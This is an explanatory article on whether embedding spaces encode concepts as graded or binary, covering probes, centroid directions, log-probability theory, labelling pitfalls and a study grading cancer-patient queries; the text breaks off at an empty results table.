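# Graded or binary: testing how embedding spaces encode concepts

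## Embeddings, directions and the linear representation hypothesis

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a trained machine-learning model uses to represent an item such as a word, an image or a food. Training sets these numbers, and a single number usually means nothing to a person. However, researchers have found that many human concepts, such as gender or sentiment, correspond to directions in the vector space. The linear representation hypothesis is the family of claims that models represent concepts in this way. It does not specify whether an item's position along such a direction tracks how much of the concept the item has (graded encoding) or only whether the item has it (binary encoding).

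### Embeddings and activations

Word embeddings are the simplest case. They assign each word one real-valued vector, and words that appear in similar contexts, or that belong to one category such as country names, tend to form a cluster, as *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) explains. These embeddings are static, meaning that after training a word has the same vector wherever it occurs, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan. A static embedding of foods likewise has one vector for lemon and one for rice.

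Language models of the kind behind today's chatbots also start from static vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), but then pass the text through a stack of layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention heads in each layer bring in information from other positions in the text, other components transform the information at each position, and both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. The numbers in that vector at a given layer are the model's activations. "Bank" therefore has a new vector after every layer, and that vector depends on the words around it.

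An activation vector can serve as an embedding if the user states its layer. Researchers usually extract a direction at one fixed layer, but directions can change between layers, so a direction from layer 10 may not be the right one at layer 20. *Representations in Motion* (2026) studies these changes.

### Centroids, directions, projections and probes

Suppose a model gave every food an embedding of only two numbers, though real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands. The vectors in this table are invented.

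| Food | Sour? | Embedding | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | no | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Butter | no | (0, 3) | 2.4 |
| Honey | no | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Yoghurt | yes | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| Vinegar | yes | (4, 7) | 8.0 |
| Lemon | yes | (5, 7) | 8.6 |

The centroid of a group is the average of its embeddings. Rice, butter and honey average to (1, 2), and the sour foods average to (4, 6). Subtracting the first centroid from the second gives (3, 4), an arrow that points from the "no" foods towards the "yes" foods. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the arrow by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction, or axis, for sourness.

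An item's projection is a single number that measures how far along the direction the item lies. Multiplying the item's numbers by the direction's numbers, pair by pair, and adding the results gives the projection. Lemon's projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6, and rice's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The average projection is 2.2 for the foods that are not sour and 7.2 for those that are. A threshold halfway between these averages, at 4.7, sorts all six foods correctly, though yoghurt is only just on the correct side.

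A probe is a simple model, usually linear, fitted to predict a label from embeddings. For a yes/no label, the fitting procedure looks for weights and an offset that make the weighted sum of an item's numbers, plus the offset, positive for "yes" items and negative for "no" items. In the table, a probe with weights of (1, 0) and an offset of −2.5 ignores the second number and also classifies all six items correctly. Because (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) point in different directions, even this toy example has more than one candidate for "the sourness direction".

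Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the displacement between two centroids and the weights of a probe are different kinds of object. The displacement can be added to an embedding, while the weights are a rule for reading a value from one. They are easy to confuse because computers store both as lists of numbers. Stretching the first coordinate of the food space tenfold would change the displacement (3, 4) to (30, 4), but the probe's first weight would have to shrink from 1 to 0.1 to give the same readings. Partly for this reason, the paper describes the linear representation hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family of claims".

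### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea became prominent with word analogies. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and got a vector very close to "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" is therefore roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". Their method correctly answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions, which was surprisingly good for vectors that weren't trained to solve analogies. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) then developed new models designed to preserve this linear structure.

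In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) judged the standard analogy test flawed because it mixes up two properties. The first is whether vectors from countries to capitals point in roughly the same direction even when the pairs are mismatched, as with France and London. The second is whether correctly matched pairs, such as France and Paris, share a regular transformation beyond that. Fournier and colleagues still found linguistic regularities in several popular embeddings.

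Other researchers meanwhile fitted linear probes to the inner layers of neural networks. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, trace this work to a 2016 study of vision models by Alain and Bengio, which found that linear classifiers could detect a cat or a dog more easily from deeper layers.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. An activation vector is then a sum of directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, though they acknowledge that a satisfactory definition is hard to find.

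The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" dates back to at least 1976. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found it in a cognitive science paper from that year about the idea that people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line, which is a claim about degree. By their count, two new papers used the term in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

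Most of the recent papers in their catalogue treat the hypothesis as a working assumption and build tools on it. One common tool is the difference between centroids, as in the food example. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applies a version of this to 1,036 concepts, using pairs of stories about a concept and its opposite. Another tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns, without labels, to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. A sparse autoencoder trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased the activation along it, the model wrote more about the bridge. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch, gives the hypothesis a formal theory that connects directions, probes and interventions of this sort.

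### The strong and weak versions

Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two versions of the claim that "features are directions". The strong version says that all the features a network uses are directions, while the weak version says only that some are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative.

A single good counterexample is enough to refute the strong version of the hypothesis, and researchers have found several. Lee and colleagues list the days of the week and the months of the year, which some language models arrange in a circle, as well as an older type of network that encodes a token's position in concentric shells. A single direction can't capture a circle, because the days have to loop around, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "a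 useful approximation that holds in some settings".

Most papers rely in practice on the weak version, which Lee and colleagues think is the harder of the two to handle. No counterexample can refute it. If someone shows that the days of the week form a circle, a defender can reply that the hypothesis covers only some concepts and that the days of the week were never among them. Supporting evidence does not accumulate well either. A direction that turns "king" into "queen" is evidence about gendered nouns, but not about gender bias in sentences about nurses, though both are called gender. Models also keep changing, so a finding about one language model may not carry over to the model that replaces it.

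Their remedy is to give up asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. A claim that someone could refute has to name the model, the location inside it, the feature, and the data on which to evaluate the claim. The survey supplies examples of why each is needed:

- **Model.** In two language models, linear relations emerged for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, and failed to emerge for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. A model trained on other text could differ.
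- **Location.** In a study of a 28-layer model, probes and interventions worked best at layer 15 for a range of features that included truthfulness and sycophancy. The main mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer.
- **Feature.** Linear probes on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello did rather badly at telling black stones from white, with 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.
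- **Data.** GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

The survey's formal definition gives each feature a set of possible labels, an error measure and a tolerance. A model represents the feature linearly, at a given location and on a given dataset, if some weights W and offset b keep the average error of W × embedding + b, compared with the true labels, within the tolerance. A separate test is needed to determine whether the model uses the representation to produce its output.

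### What "there is a direction" leaves open

This is more precise, but it does not by itself settle whether position along a direction comes in degrees. In the six-food example, sourness passes the survey's test with yes/no labels and no errors allowed. If we swap the embeddings of lemon and yoghurt, the centroids don't change, because both foods are in the sour group. The direction, the threshold and the score of six out of six therefore stay the same, and the claim that the model represents sourness linearly is as true as before. But the projections of the sour foods, which originally increased roughly from mild to sharp (yoghurt 5.0, vinegar 8.0, lemon 8.6), are now in the reverse order.

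The survey's definition allows labels that are either yes or no or numbers on a scale. Someone who reports that a model "linearly represents" sourness may therefore have tested whether it encodes how sour something is or only whether it is sour, and a reader has to check the labels and the scoring rule to find out which.

A projection is a continuous value whether the model encodes a concept as graded or binary, so the projection alone can't distinguish the two. A model that encoded only whether something is sour would still place lemon at 8.6 and vinegar at 8.0, or the reverse, because of variation unrelated to taste. A threshold turns any projection into a yes/no rule, but the rule's success is little evidence of how the items on either side of the threshold are ordered.

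Much of the literature nevertheless builds the graded reading into its definitions. For Barez and colleagues, the projection approximately measures the strength of a feature. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses it to approximate the extent to which a concept is present. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah went further and made "Intensity as Scaling" one of two conditions for calling a representation linear. Under this condition, a feature at a higher intensity should be represented by a longer arrow in the same direction. If a concept's intensity varied in the world but the arrow's length did not, the representation would not be linear by this definition. Garg and colleagues define features as functions that return any real number, but their examples include both whether a text has positive sentiment, which comes in degrees, and whether it is a question, which hardly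 does.

These assumptions are reasonable starting points for a theory, and they may well be correct for some concepts, but a probe can work well for a concept that violates them. *Epicure* (2026), a study of food ingredient embeddings, reported this pattern for sour and bitter, which it called "binary rather than graded".

When search results are ranked by their projection, the order within the relevant results is meaningful only if the encoding is graded. Under binary encoding, the top result is no more sour, or more relevant, than the tenth. The difference also matters when setting the threshold of a monitor that watches a model's activations for, say, harmful content. A higher threshold picks out the more serious cases if the encoding is graded, but under binary encoding it only produces fewer false alarms and more misses.

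## What graded, binary and other encodings predict

A test for graded encoding starts with items whose levels are known, such as foods that tasters have scored for sourness from 0 (not sour) to 4 (extremely sour). A researcher projects every food onto the sourness direction and averages the projections at each level k to get m(k). The rival hypotheses predict different patterns in the five averages, m(0) to m(4).

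### The average projection at each level

An encoding is graded if m(k) rises from each level to the next. A linear gradient is a graded encoding in which m(k) rises in equal steps. In a binary encoding, m(k) has one value at every level below some boundary and a higher value at every level above it. The boundary may fall anywhere on the scale. For example, tasters might give a 1 to foods with a trace of acid that nobody would call sour, and the boundary would then fall between 1 and 2.

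Some encodings are neither simply graded nor simply binary. If the encoding has a threshold followed by a rise, the embeddings distinguish degrees of sourness only among sour foods. The levels could also form separate clusters in no particular order, or their centroids could follow the order of the levels along a curve. The averages in this table are invented.

| Encoding | m(0) | m(1) | m(2) | m(3) | m(4) |
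|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear gradient | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Graded, unequal steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Threshold, then a rise | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Separate clusters, no order | 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Half circle, projected from end to end | 0 | 1.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 8 |
| Same half circle, projected at right angles | 0 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 | 0 |

Five of the seven rows start at 0 and end at 8, so comparing only the least and most sour foods can't distinguish those five. Telling a gradient from a step therefore depends on the middle levels.

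The plain graded hypothesis depends only on the order of the levels. A linear gradient is a stronger claim because it also depends on how the levels are numbered. If the difference in taste between a 3 and a 4 is much larger than the difference between a 0 and a 1, equal steps in m(k) do not mean that projection is proportional to sourness.

The last two rows describe the same five centroids, spaced evenly around a half circle. The encoding looks graded along one axis, but rises and falls along the other. A pattern in m(k) therefore always depends on the axis chosen. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues studied the full circles of days and months, and found that moving a model's hidden state around the circle changes its output predictably. Lee and colleagues also list a spiral, which some models use for the numbers in two-digit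 addition.

A curve can be consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. Each point on the half circle is a sum of two directions, and the last two rows of the table give the amount of each. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) makes the more general point that concepts with "heavily correlated coefficients" can combine into non-linear structures. Yao and colleagues likewise count a circle as compatible with linearity, provided the claim is about a two-dimensional plane and not a single direction. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Chris Olah considered requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity, up to some noise. The half circle could roughly meet that requirement, but a full circle couldn't.

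### Graded labels, graded encodings and graded confidence

Graded labels mean that someone scored the items in a dataset on a scale, but the concept itself may not come in degrees. For example, if six out of ten people say that a tomato is a fruit, a label of 0.6 records how much they disagree, even if none of them thinks a tomato is 60% fruit.

Whether an encoding is graded depends on the embeddings, not on whether the foods are scored from 0 to 4 or labelled yes/no. In the six-food example, the projections of yoghurt, vinegar and lemon rise from level to level even with yes/no labels.

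Graded confidence reflects how strongly an input supports a yes-or-no fact. If a page is in either French or Spanish and its first word is "la", both languages are still possible, so a model predicting the next word from that word alone should give substantial probability to each. After a few more words, one language will usually have nearly all the probability.

Confidence is easy to mistake for degree because both can produce a smooth range of projections. There is also a theoretical reason to expect language models to encode confidence as position along a direction.

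### Why next-token training yields log-probabilities

The argument comes from *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that hidden concepts, such as a text's topic or language, generate both the context x and the next token y. Each concept has a finite number of possible values. Here, c is one setting of all the concepts, and p(c|x) is its probability given the context.

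The first step uses the form of the model's output. A language model turns the context into a vector f(x), takes its dot product with a vector g(y) for each possible next token, and converts the results to probabilities with a function called the softmax. This function exponentiates each result and divides by the total. The total is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

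log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

The second step assumes that training has succeeded, so the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Liu and colleagues then use Bayes' rule to rewrite log p(y|x) as a weighted average of the values of log p(c|x), plus a term that depends only on the token, minus a remainder. The weights also depend only on the token.

Each comparison between tokens therefore gives one linear equation for f(x). If the token vectors differ from one another in enough directions, there are enough equations to solve for f(x) completely, and the solution is

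f(x) ≈ A × [the list of log p(c|x) for every c] + b

where the matrix A and the vector b are the same for all contexts. In words, the context's vector is a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts. The result is exact if the context and the next token together settle the value of every concept. When they only nearly settle it, the result is approximate and needs two further conditions, which limit how much the probabilities of the concepts differ from one token to another.

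For a binary concept, the result explains why two contexts that differ only in that concept have vectors that differ along one direction, and why a linear probe can recover the concept's probability. The natural scale is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

Liu and colleagues checked part of this on 27 binary concepts. They computed a direction for each concept from pairs of words, trained a separate linear classifier for each, and multiplied the directions by the classifiers' weights. As predicted, each classifier matched its own concept's direction far better than the other directions in the LLaMA-2 and Pythia model families. This is good evidence that directions and probes are connected, but it isn't evidence about degrees, because all the concepts were binary.

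### A yes-or-no concept with a smooth spread

Suppose a model reads short extracts from pages that are equally likely to be French or Spanish. Some words are equally likely in both languages, and each of the rest is four times as likely in one as in the other. Given the language, the words are independent. Each Spanish-leaning word then adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to the log-odds of Spanish, and each French-leaning word subtracts the same amount. The theory suggests that the projection equals the log-odds up to scale and offset. If it does, with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, the results are as follows.

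| Spanish-leaning minus French-leaning words | Probability of Spanish | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6% | −2.8 |
| −1 | 20% | −1.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 94% | 2.8 |

Each page is in only one language, yet the projections form a perfect linear gradient. A researcher who sorted the extracts into five levels of "Spanishness" could conclude that the model encodes how Spanish a text is.

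The spread continues among the clear cases because log-odds have no upper limit. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% moves the projection by 2.3, about as far as raising it from 50% to 91%. So even for a strictly yes-or-no concept, the "yes" items can project to different points.

For sourness, degree and confidence probably rise together. A recipe with the juice of three lemons leaves less doubt that the dish is sour than one with a spoonful of yoghurt. The average projection could then rise with the tasters' scores even if the hidden concept had only two values. To separate the graded and binary explanations, a researcher needs items for which they predict different projections. For example, a text that describes a broth as "faintly sour" leaves little doubt that the broth is sour but puts it low on the scale.

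Liu and colleagues' theorem also allows sourness to be a hidden concept with five values, one for each level. Its prediction then depends on how the probability is spread over the levels, which the theorem does not fix. Suppose an axis measures log p(4|x) − log p(0|x) and A preserves this difference. If the probability falls off around the true level like a bell curve with a standard deviation of one level, the five averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, which is a linear gradient. If the true level instead has a probability of 96% and the other four have 1% each, the averages are −4.6, 0, 0, 0 and 4.6, and the axis does not distinguish the three middle levels.

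### Directions from pairs of words

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose a related theory in which a concept is something that can change while everything else stays the same. Their evidence for male⇒female is a set of counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", whose members differ only in that concept. They restrict the theory to binary concepts whose value follows directly from the output word, so that "king" always means male.

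A language model has one set of vectors for contexts and another for output words. The concept has a direction among the output words if the differences "queen" − "king", "woman" − "man" and so on are all positive multiples of one vector. The softmax step from the previous argument then implies that, for any context, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal a positive constant times the projection of the context's vector onto that direction. The same holds for the other pairs, with the same direction but possibly a different constant.

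Pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" give a second direction. Adding it to a context's vector raises the probability of the female word in each word pair but does not affect concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in English or French. Park and colleagues show that the two directions coincide when angles and lengths are measured in a suitable way, which they call a causal inner product.

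They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, as with "bus" and "seats". As they added more of the male⇒female direction to the embedding of "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

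This experiment varies how much of the direction is added, but the concept remains binary. Adding more makes a female word more probable without making the monarch more female.

Several of the 27 concepts involve degree in the ordinary sense. One pairs "brief" with "long", another "bad" with "worse", and a third "bad" with "worst". The theory treats each as a separate binary concept with its own direction. It does not require "worse" to lie between "bad" and "worst" on a shared axis, as a graded encoding would. The differences within a set of pairs may also vary in length, but these lengths do not represent amounts in the theory.

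Counterfactual pairs have other limits. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method needs pairs of single tokens, which a concept such as truthfulness does not have, and that one pair can fit several concepts. The second problem applies to sourness, since lemon and sugar also differ in colour, texture and much else.

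### Vectors for attributes and polytopes for categories

Many concepts have no natural opposite. Something that is not an animal, for example, could be a plant or a chair. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such concepts by adding a requirement. Moving a context along the animal direction must make animal words more likely as a group, without changing the relative probabilities of words or categories within the group, such as "dog" and "cat", or mammals and birds.

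If this requirement holds perfectly, every word with the attribute has the same projection onto the direction, and every word without it has a projection of zero, given a suitable choice of origin. For example, "cat" and "dog" have the same projection onto the direction for "animal". The encoding is therefore strictly binary for output words.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model's output words included lemon, with a projection of 8.6 onto a sourness direction, and yoghurt, with a projection of 5.0. Adding half a unit of the direction to a context would multiply the odds of lemon against yoghurt by e^(0.5 × 3.6), or about 6. The direction would then change which sour food the text is likely to mention, which would violate the requirement.

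The requirement is reasonable for "animal", but it rules out a graded encoding in advance for a concept that comes in degrees. A direction for sourness, for example, should give lemon a higher value than yoghurt. The theorem therefore describes how a binary attribute should be encoded, but we can't use it to determine whether a model encodes sourness as a binary attribute.

A shared projection also gives the attribute a natural size. Park and colleagues use it as the length of the attribute's vector, which turns a direction into a vector they can add and subtract. For example, subtracting the "plant" vector from the "animal" vector gives the direction from "plant" to "animal". The length is one number for the whole attribute, so it does not measure how strongly any one word has the attribute.

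A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape with the vector for each value at one corner. For natural categories, this shape is provably a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron, so four values give a tetrahedron.

The corners of a simplex have no built-in order. If the five levels of sourness were the corners of a simplex, one axis would put them in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 with equal steps, another would produce a single jump, and other axes would give every other possible order. A researcher who searches for an axis can therefore find one on which separate clusters look like a gradient.

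Park and colleagues tested the attribute vectors on Google's Gemma-2B model with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members of the noun categories averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the words' vectors as a control, the held-out words fell near 0.

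These results support the existence of attribute vectors but are weaker evidence that all members have equal projections. Park and colleagues don't expect exact equality from a trained model, only a small spread around each of the two values. They also estimate each vector by finding a direction on which the members of a category vary little, which favours nearly equal projections. And the average and standard deviation for each category can't show whether the remaining spread is related to a graded property, such as how typical each animal is.

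The geometric evidence for polytopes is more disputed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the polytopes and right angles in both papers occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. Lee and colleagues cite related work in which random vectors in high-dimensional spaces were also nearly at right angles. This criticism applies more to the shapes and angles than to the separation between members and other words.

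### Strength, and the layers the theory covers

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) states that a direction in the original theory encodes the attribute, "not its strength". Xiong then adds a form of degree by using a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to convert each projection into a number between 0 and 1, where a projection at the threshold becomes 0.5. Xiong calls this number a fuzzy degree of membership.

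However, a linear probe typically uses the same formula to give the probability that a yes-or-no label is "yes". A value of 0.7 for "can fly" could mean that an animal flies to some extent or that it probably flies. Xiong's evaluation can't separate these readings because the language model GPT-4o, which generated its reference labels, marked only whether an animal has each attribute.

The theorems by Park and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues cover only the last layer, where the softmax connects the context's vector to the output words. Many of the known non-linear examples also come from that layer. Lee and colleagues say it is an open problem why linear structure is clearer in the middle layers.

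These results apply even less to static embeddings. A static embedding gives lemon only one vector, so context cannot make its sourness more or less certain. The log-probability argument therefore does not directly predict where lemon should fall.

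## Choosing the items and the labels

To calculate the averages m(0) to m(4), a researcher needs a set of items and a level for each one. Poorly chosen items or levels can make a binary encoding look graded or a graded one look binary, as in this invented example.

| True encoding | Labelling error | m(0) | m(1) | m(2) | m(3) | m(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: sour foods at 8, others at 0 | Sour foods make up 25%, 50% and 75% of levels 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
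| Linear gradient: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Sour foods scattered evenly over levels 1 to 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, the labellers confused sour foods with foods that aren't sour, which made a step look like a perfect gradient. In the second, they recognised every sour food but couldn't tell how sour it was, which made a gradient look like a perfect step.

### Human ratings

For a concept that depends on perception, such as sourness, human ratings are the most direct evidence, but their averages can mislead. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, examined a database in which about 25 people rated each of 40,000 English words from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). An average of 3 may reflect disagreement rather than moderate concreteness, since a word such as "deed" can mean a legal document or an action. Pollock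 found that raters disagreed about nearly every word in the middle of the scale. Raters also disagree about size. *Non-arbitrary mappings between size and sound of English words* reports that 27% of the words in one large database had standard deviations above 1.5 on a 7-point scale.

This is a serious problem for a graded test, which depends on the middle levels. Pollock recommends choosing items with low standard deviations, though doing so may leave few items in the middle.

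Graded ratings don't prove that a concept comes in degrees. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, asked people whether being an odd number is a matter of degree. The participants said it was not, but still gave graded ratings when asked how good an example of an odd number each number was. "How sour is this?" is therefore a safer question than "How good an example of a sour food is this?"

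### Physical measurements

Laboratory values, such as acidity or grams of sugar, don't depend on anyone's opinion or on any text. They have real units, so a researcher can test whether the gradient is linear as well as whether the items are in the right order.

Measurements capture a physical quantity, which may differ from the concept. As *Epicure* points out, bread and cheese contain a lot of sodium without tasting salty, so embeddings could encode saltiness well even if projections fail to track sodium. Measurements may also be missing more often for some kinds of item than for others. *Epicure* matched 712 of its 1,032 ingredients to US government data, and the rest were mostly culturally specific foods, such as gochujang, or mixtures, such as Worcestershire sauce.

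### Another model's judgments

A language model can label thousands of items cheaply, but it may have been trained on much of the same text as the embeddings. If recipe websites rarely mention that a food is sour, the labels and the embeddings could both miss it. Agreement between them would then show only that the embeddings match how people write about food, not how it tastes.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of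 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. A second labelling model is therefore a poor check on the first, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that shared errors can make a consensus among models look stronger than it is. These studies compared language models only with one another, so they don't measure how many errors a language model shares with, say, a set of food embeddings.

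Labelling errors can also change a study's conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best model led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones, which matters here because the case for a binary encoding is partly that no gradient was found. Using only 100 human labels reduced false positives to around 10%, but the smaller sample can also miss real effects.

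A sensible compromise is to have people label a sample and compare the model's labels with theirs. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, refined their labelling prompt until the model agreed with at least 360 hand-made yes/no labels more than 90% of the time. For an ordinal scale, the comparison should cover each level separately, since a labeller can have high overall accuracy and still be unreliable in the middle of the scale.

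### Yes/no labels and levels

Some studies use one set of labels for the ordinal test and another for the binary test. If the two tests give different results, the cause could be the labels and not the embeddings. In *Epicure*, for example, the labelling model rated sugar "hard" on a hardness scale but output "no" when asked separately whether it was hard.

The simplest solution is to derive the yes/no labels from the scale, for example by counting levels 2 to 4 as "yes", and to repeat the test with other cut-offs. If separate yes/no labels exist, the researcher should cross-tabulate them with the levels, as in this invented example with 1,000 foods.

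| "Is it sour?" | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 700 | 150 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 20 | 40 | 15 | 5 |

The two sets of labels broadly agree, with the boundary around level 2, but the ten "no" foods at level 3 are worth rechecking. If the "yes" foods were spread evenly across the levels, the two tests would measure different concepts.

### Thin levels and duplicates

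Another problem with the table is that only five foods are at level 4. An axis from the lowest level to the highest would depend heavily on those five and on anything else they have in common.

The error can be large. Suppose embeddings have 300 dimensions, foods at each level vary equally and independently in all of them, and the true centroids of levels 0 and 4 are three standard deviations apart. With 700 foods at level 0 and five at level 4, the estimated axis would typically point about 69° away from the true one, where 90° would mean they were unrelated. With 100 foods at level 4, the error would be about 32°. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so the figures would differ. To reduce the error, the researcher can find more very sour foods or merge levels 3 and 4, though merging makes the scale coarser.

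Counts can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. The raw data behind *Epicure* had 138 entries for beef and one for cumin, so beef counted 138 times in every average. If a "savoury" group contained all the beef entries plus one each for miso, parmesan and soy sauce, beef would account for 98% of the centroid's weight.

Searching for similar embeddings won't necessarily find these duplicates. The beef entries had an average cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of 0.29, barely above the 0.28 for random ingredients, because different cuts appear in different recipes. *Epicure* instead merged entries by name and averaged their embeddings. Any remaining duplicates should stay in the same fold during cross-validation.

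### Correlated attributes and matched pairs

Very sour foods are mostly fruit and vinegar, so an axis that points towards them may encode being a fruit as well as being sour. A banana could then project further along it than yoghurt. In *Epicure*, the sweet and sour axes had a cosine similarity of 0.40, which the study attributes to fruits and condiments.

Researchers can check whether the order holds within a category, for example from banana to apple to lemon. They can also choose items so that each level has the same mix of fruit, dairy and other categories.

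The items in a matched pair differ in the concept being tested but in little else, as cream and sour cream differ in sourness and "king" and "queen" differ in gender. Subtracting one embedding from the other removes what the two have in common, and averaging over many pairs reduces the differences that vary from pair to pair. If each item appears in exactly one pair, this average equals the difference between the two centroids, so the benefit of pairing comes from the choice of items rather than the arithmetic.

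Pairing items does not remove a difference that recurs in the same direction across pairs, such as the sour item having the longer name. Pairs are also harder to make for foods than for text, because a researcher can write a new sentence but can't invent an ingredient that already has an embedding.

Abdelwahab and colleagues generated their pairs from sentences in old books. For the concept of ambition, a language model wrote two sentences with roughly the same structure as the original, one that expressed ambition and one that didn't. The researchers kept a pair only if the labelling model gave the two sentences opposite labels. A probe reached 87% accuracy from the average of the words' static vectors, before the model had processed any context, so word choice alone was enough to identify most of the labels. Word choice may be a legitimate part of expressing ambition, but the researchers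 acknowledge that subtler patterns could also reveal the labels.

### CG-Probes: pairs that differ in grade

Those pairs contrast presence with absence, so they can't test for degrees. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to graded concepts. To measure the risk in questions cancer patients might ask an AI assistant, they worked with oncologists to define three axes, each graded from 0 to 2.

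| Axis | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | A cough | Repeated diarrhoea after chemotherapy | Swollen face and trouble breathing |
| Psychological urgency | A question about side effects | Crying every day since the diagnosis | Suicidal intent |
| Topic sensitivity | Where to go for screening | The meaning of a test result | How to tell one's children |

The researchers collected 79,658 search queries from the website of a Czech cancer centre and grouped them by topic. Very few real queries had the top grades, with 28 at grade 2 for medical urgency and two for psychological urgency. The researchers reserved these for evaluation and had a language model create training examples by rewriting real queries at a higher grade, keeping their topic, length and tone. A second model checked the rewritten queries without access to the intended grades.

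To build each probe, they subtracted the embedding of a grade-0 query from that of its grade-2 partner, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1. For medical urgency, 79% of the grade-2 queries had a partner, compared with 54% for psychological urgency. For the others, they subtracted the average grade-0 embedding for the same topic or, failing that, for the whole dataset. They did not use grade-1 queries to set the direction. Two thresholds then converted each projection into a grade.

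They repeated this with four embedding models: Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Harrier-oss-27b, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Google's gemini-embedding-2. All except OpenAI's accept an instruction with the query, so the researchers varied that too.

For the evaluation, two oncologists independently graded 200 queries, 90 real and 110 synthetic. The score was quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It penalises a two-grade error four times as much as a one-grade error. These are the scores on the real queries, with three language models for comparison.

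| Axis | Between the oncologists | Best probe | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
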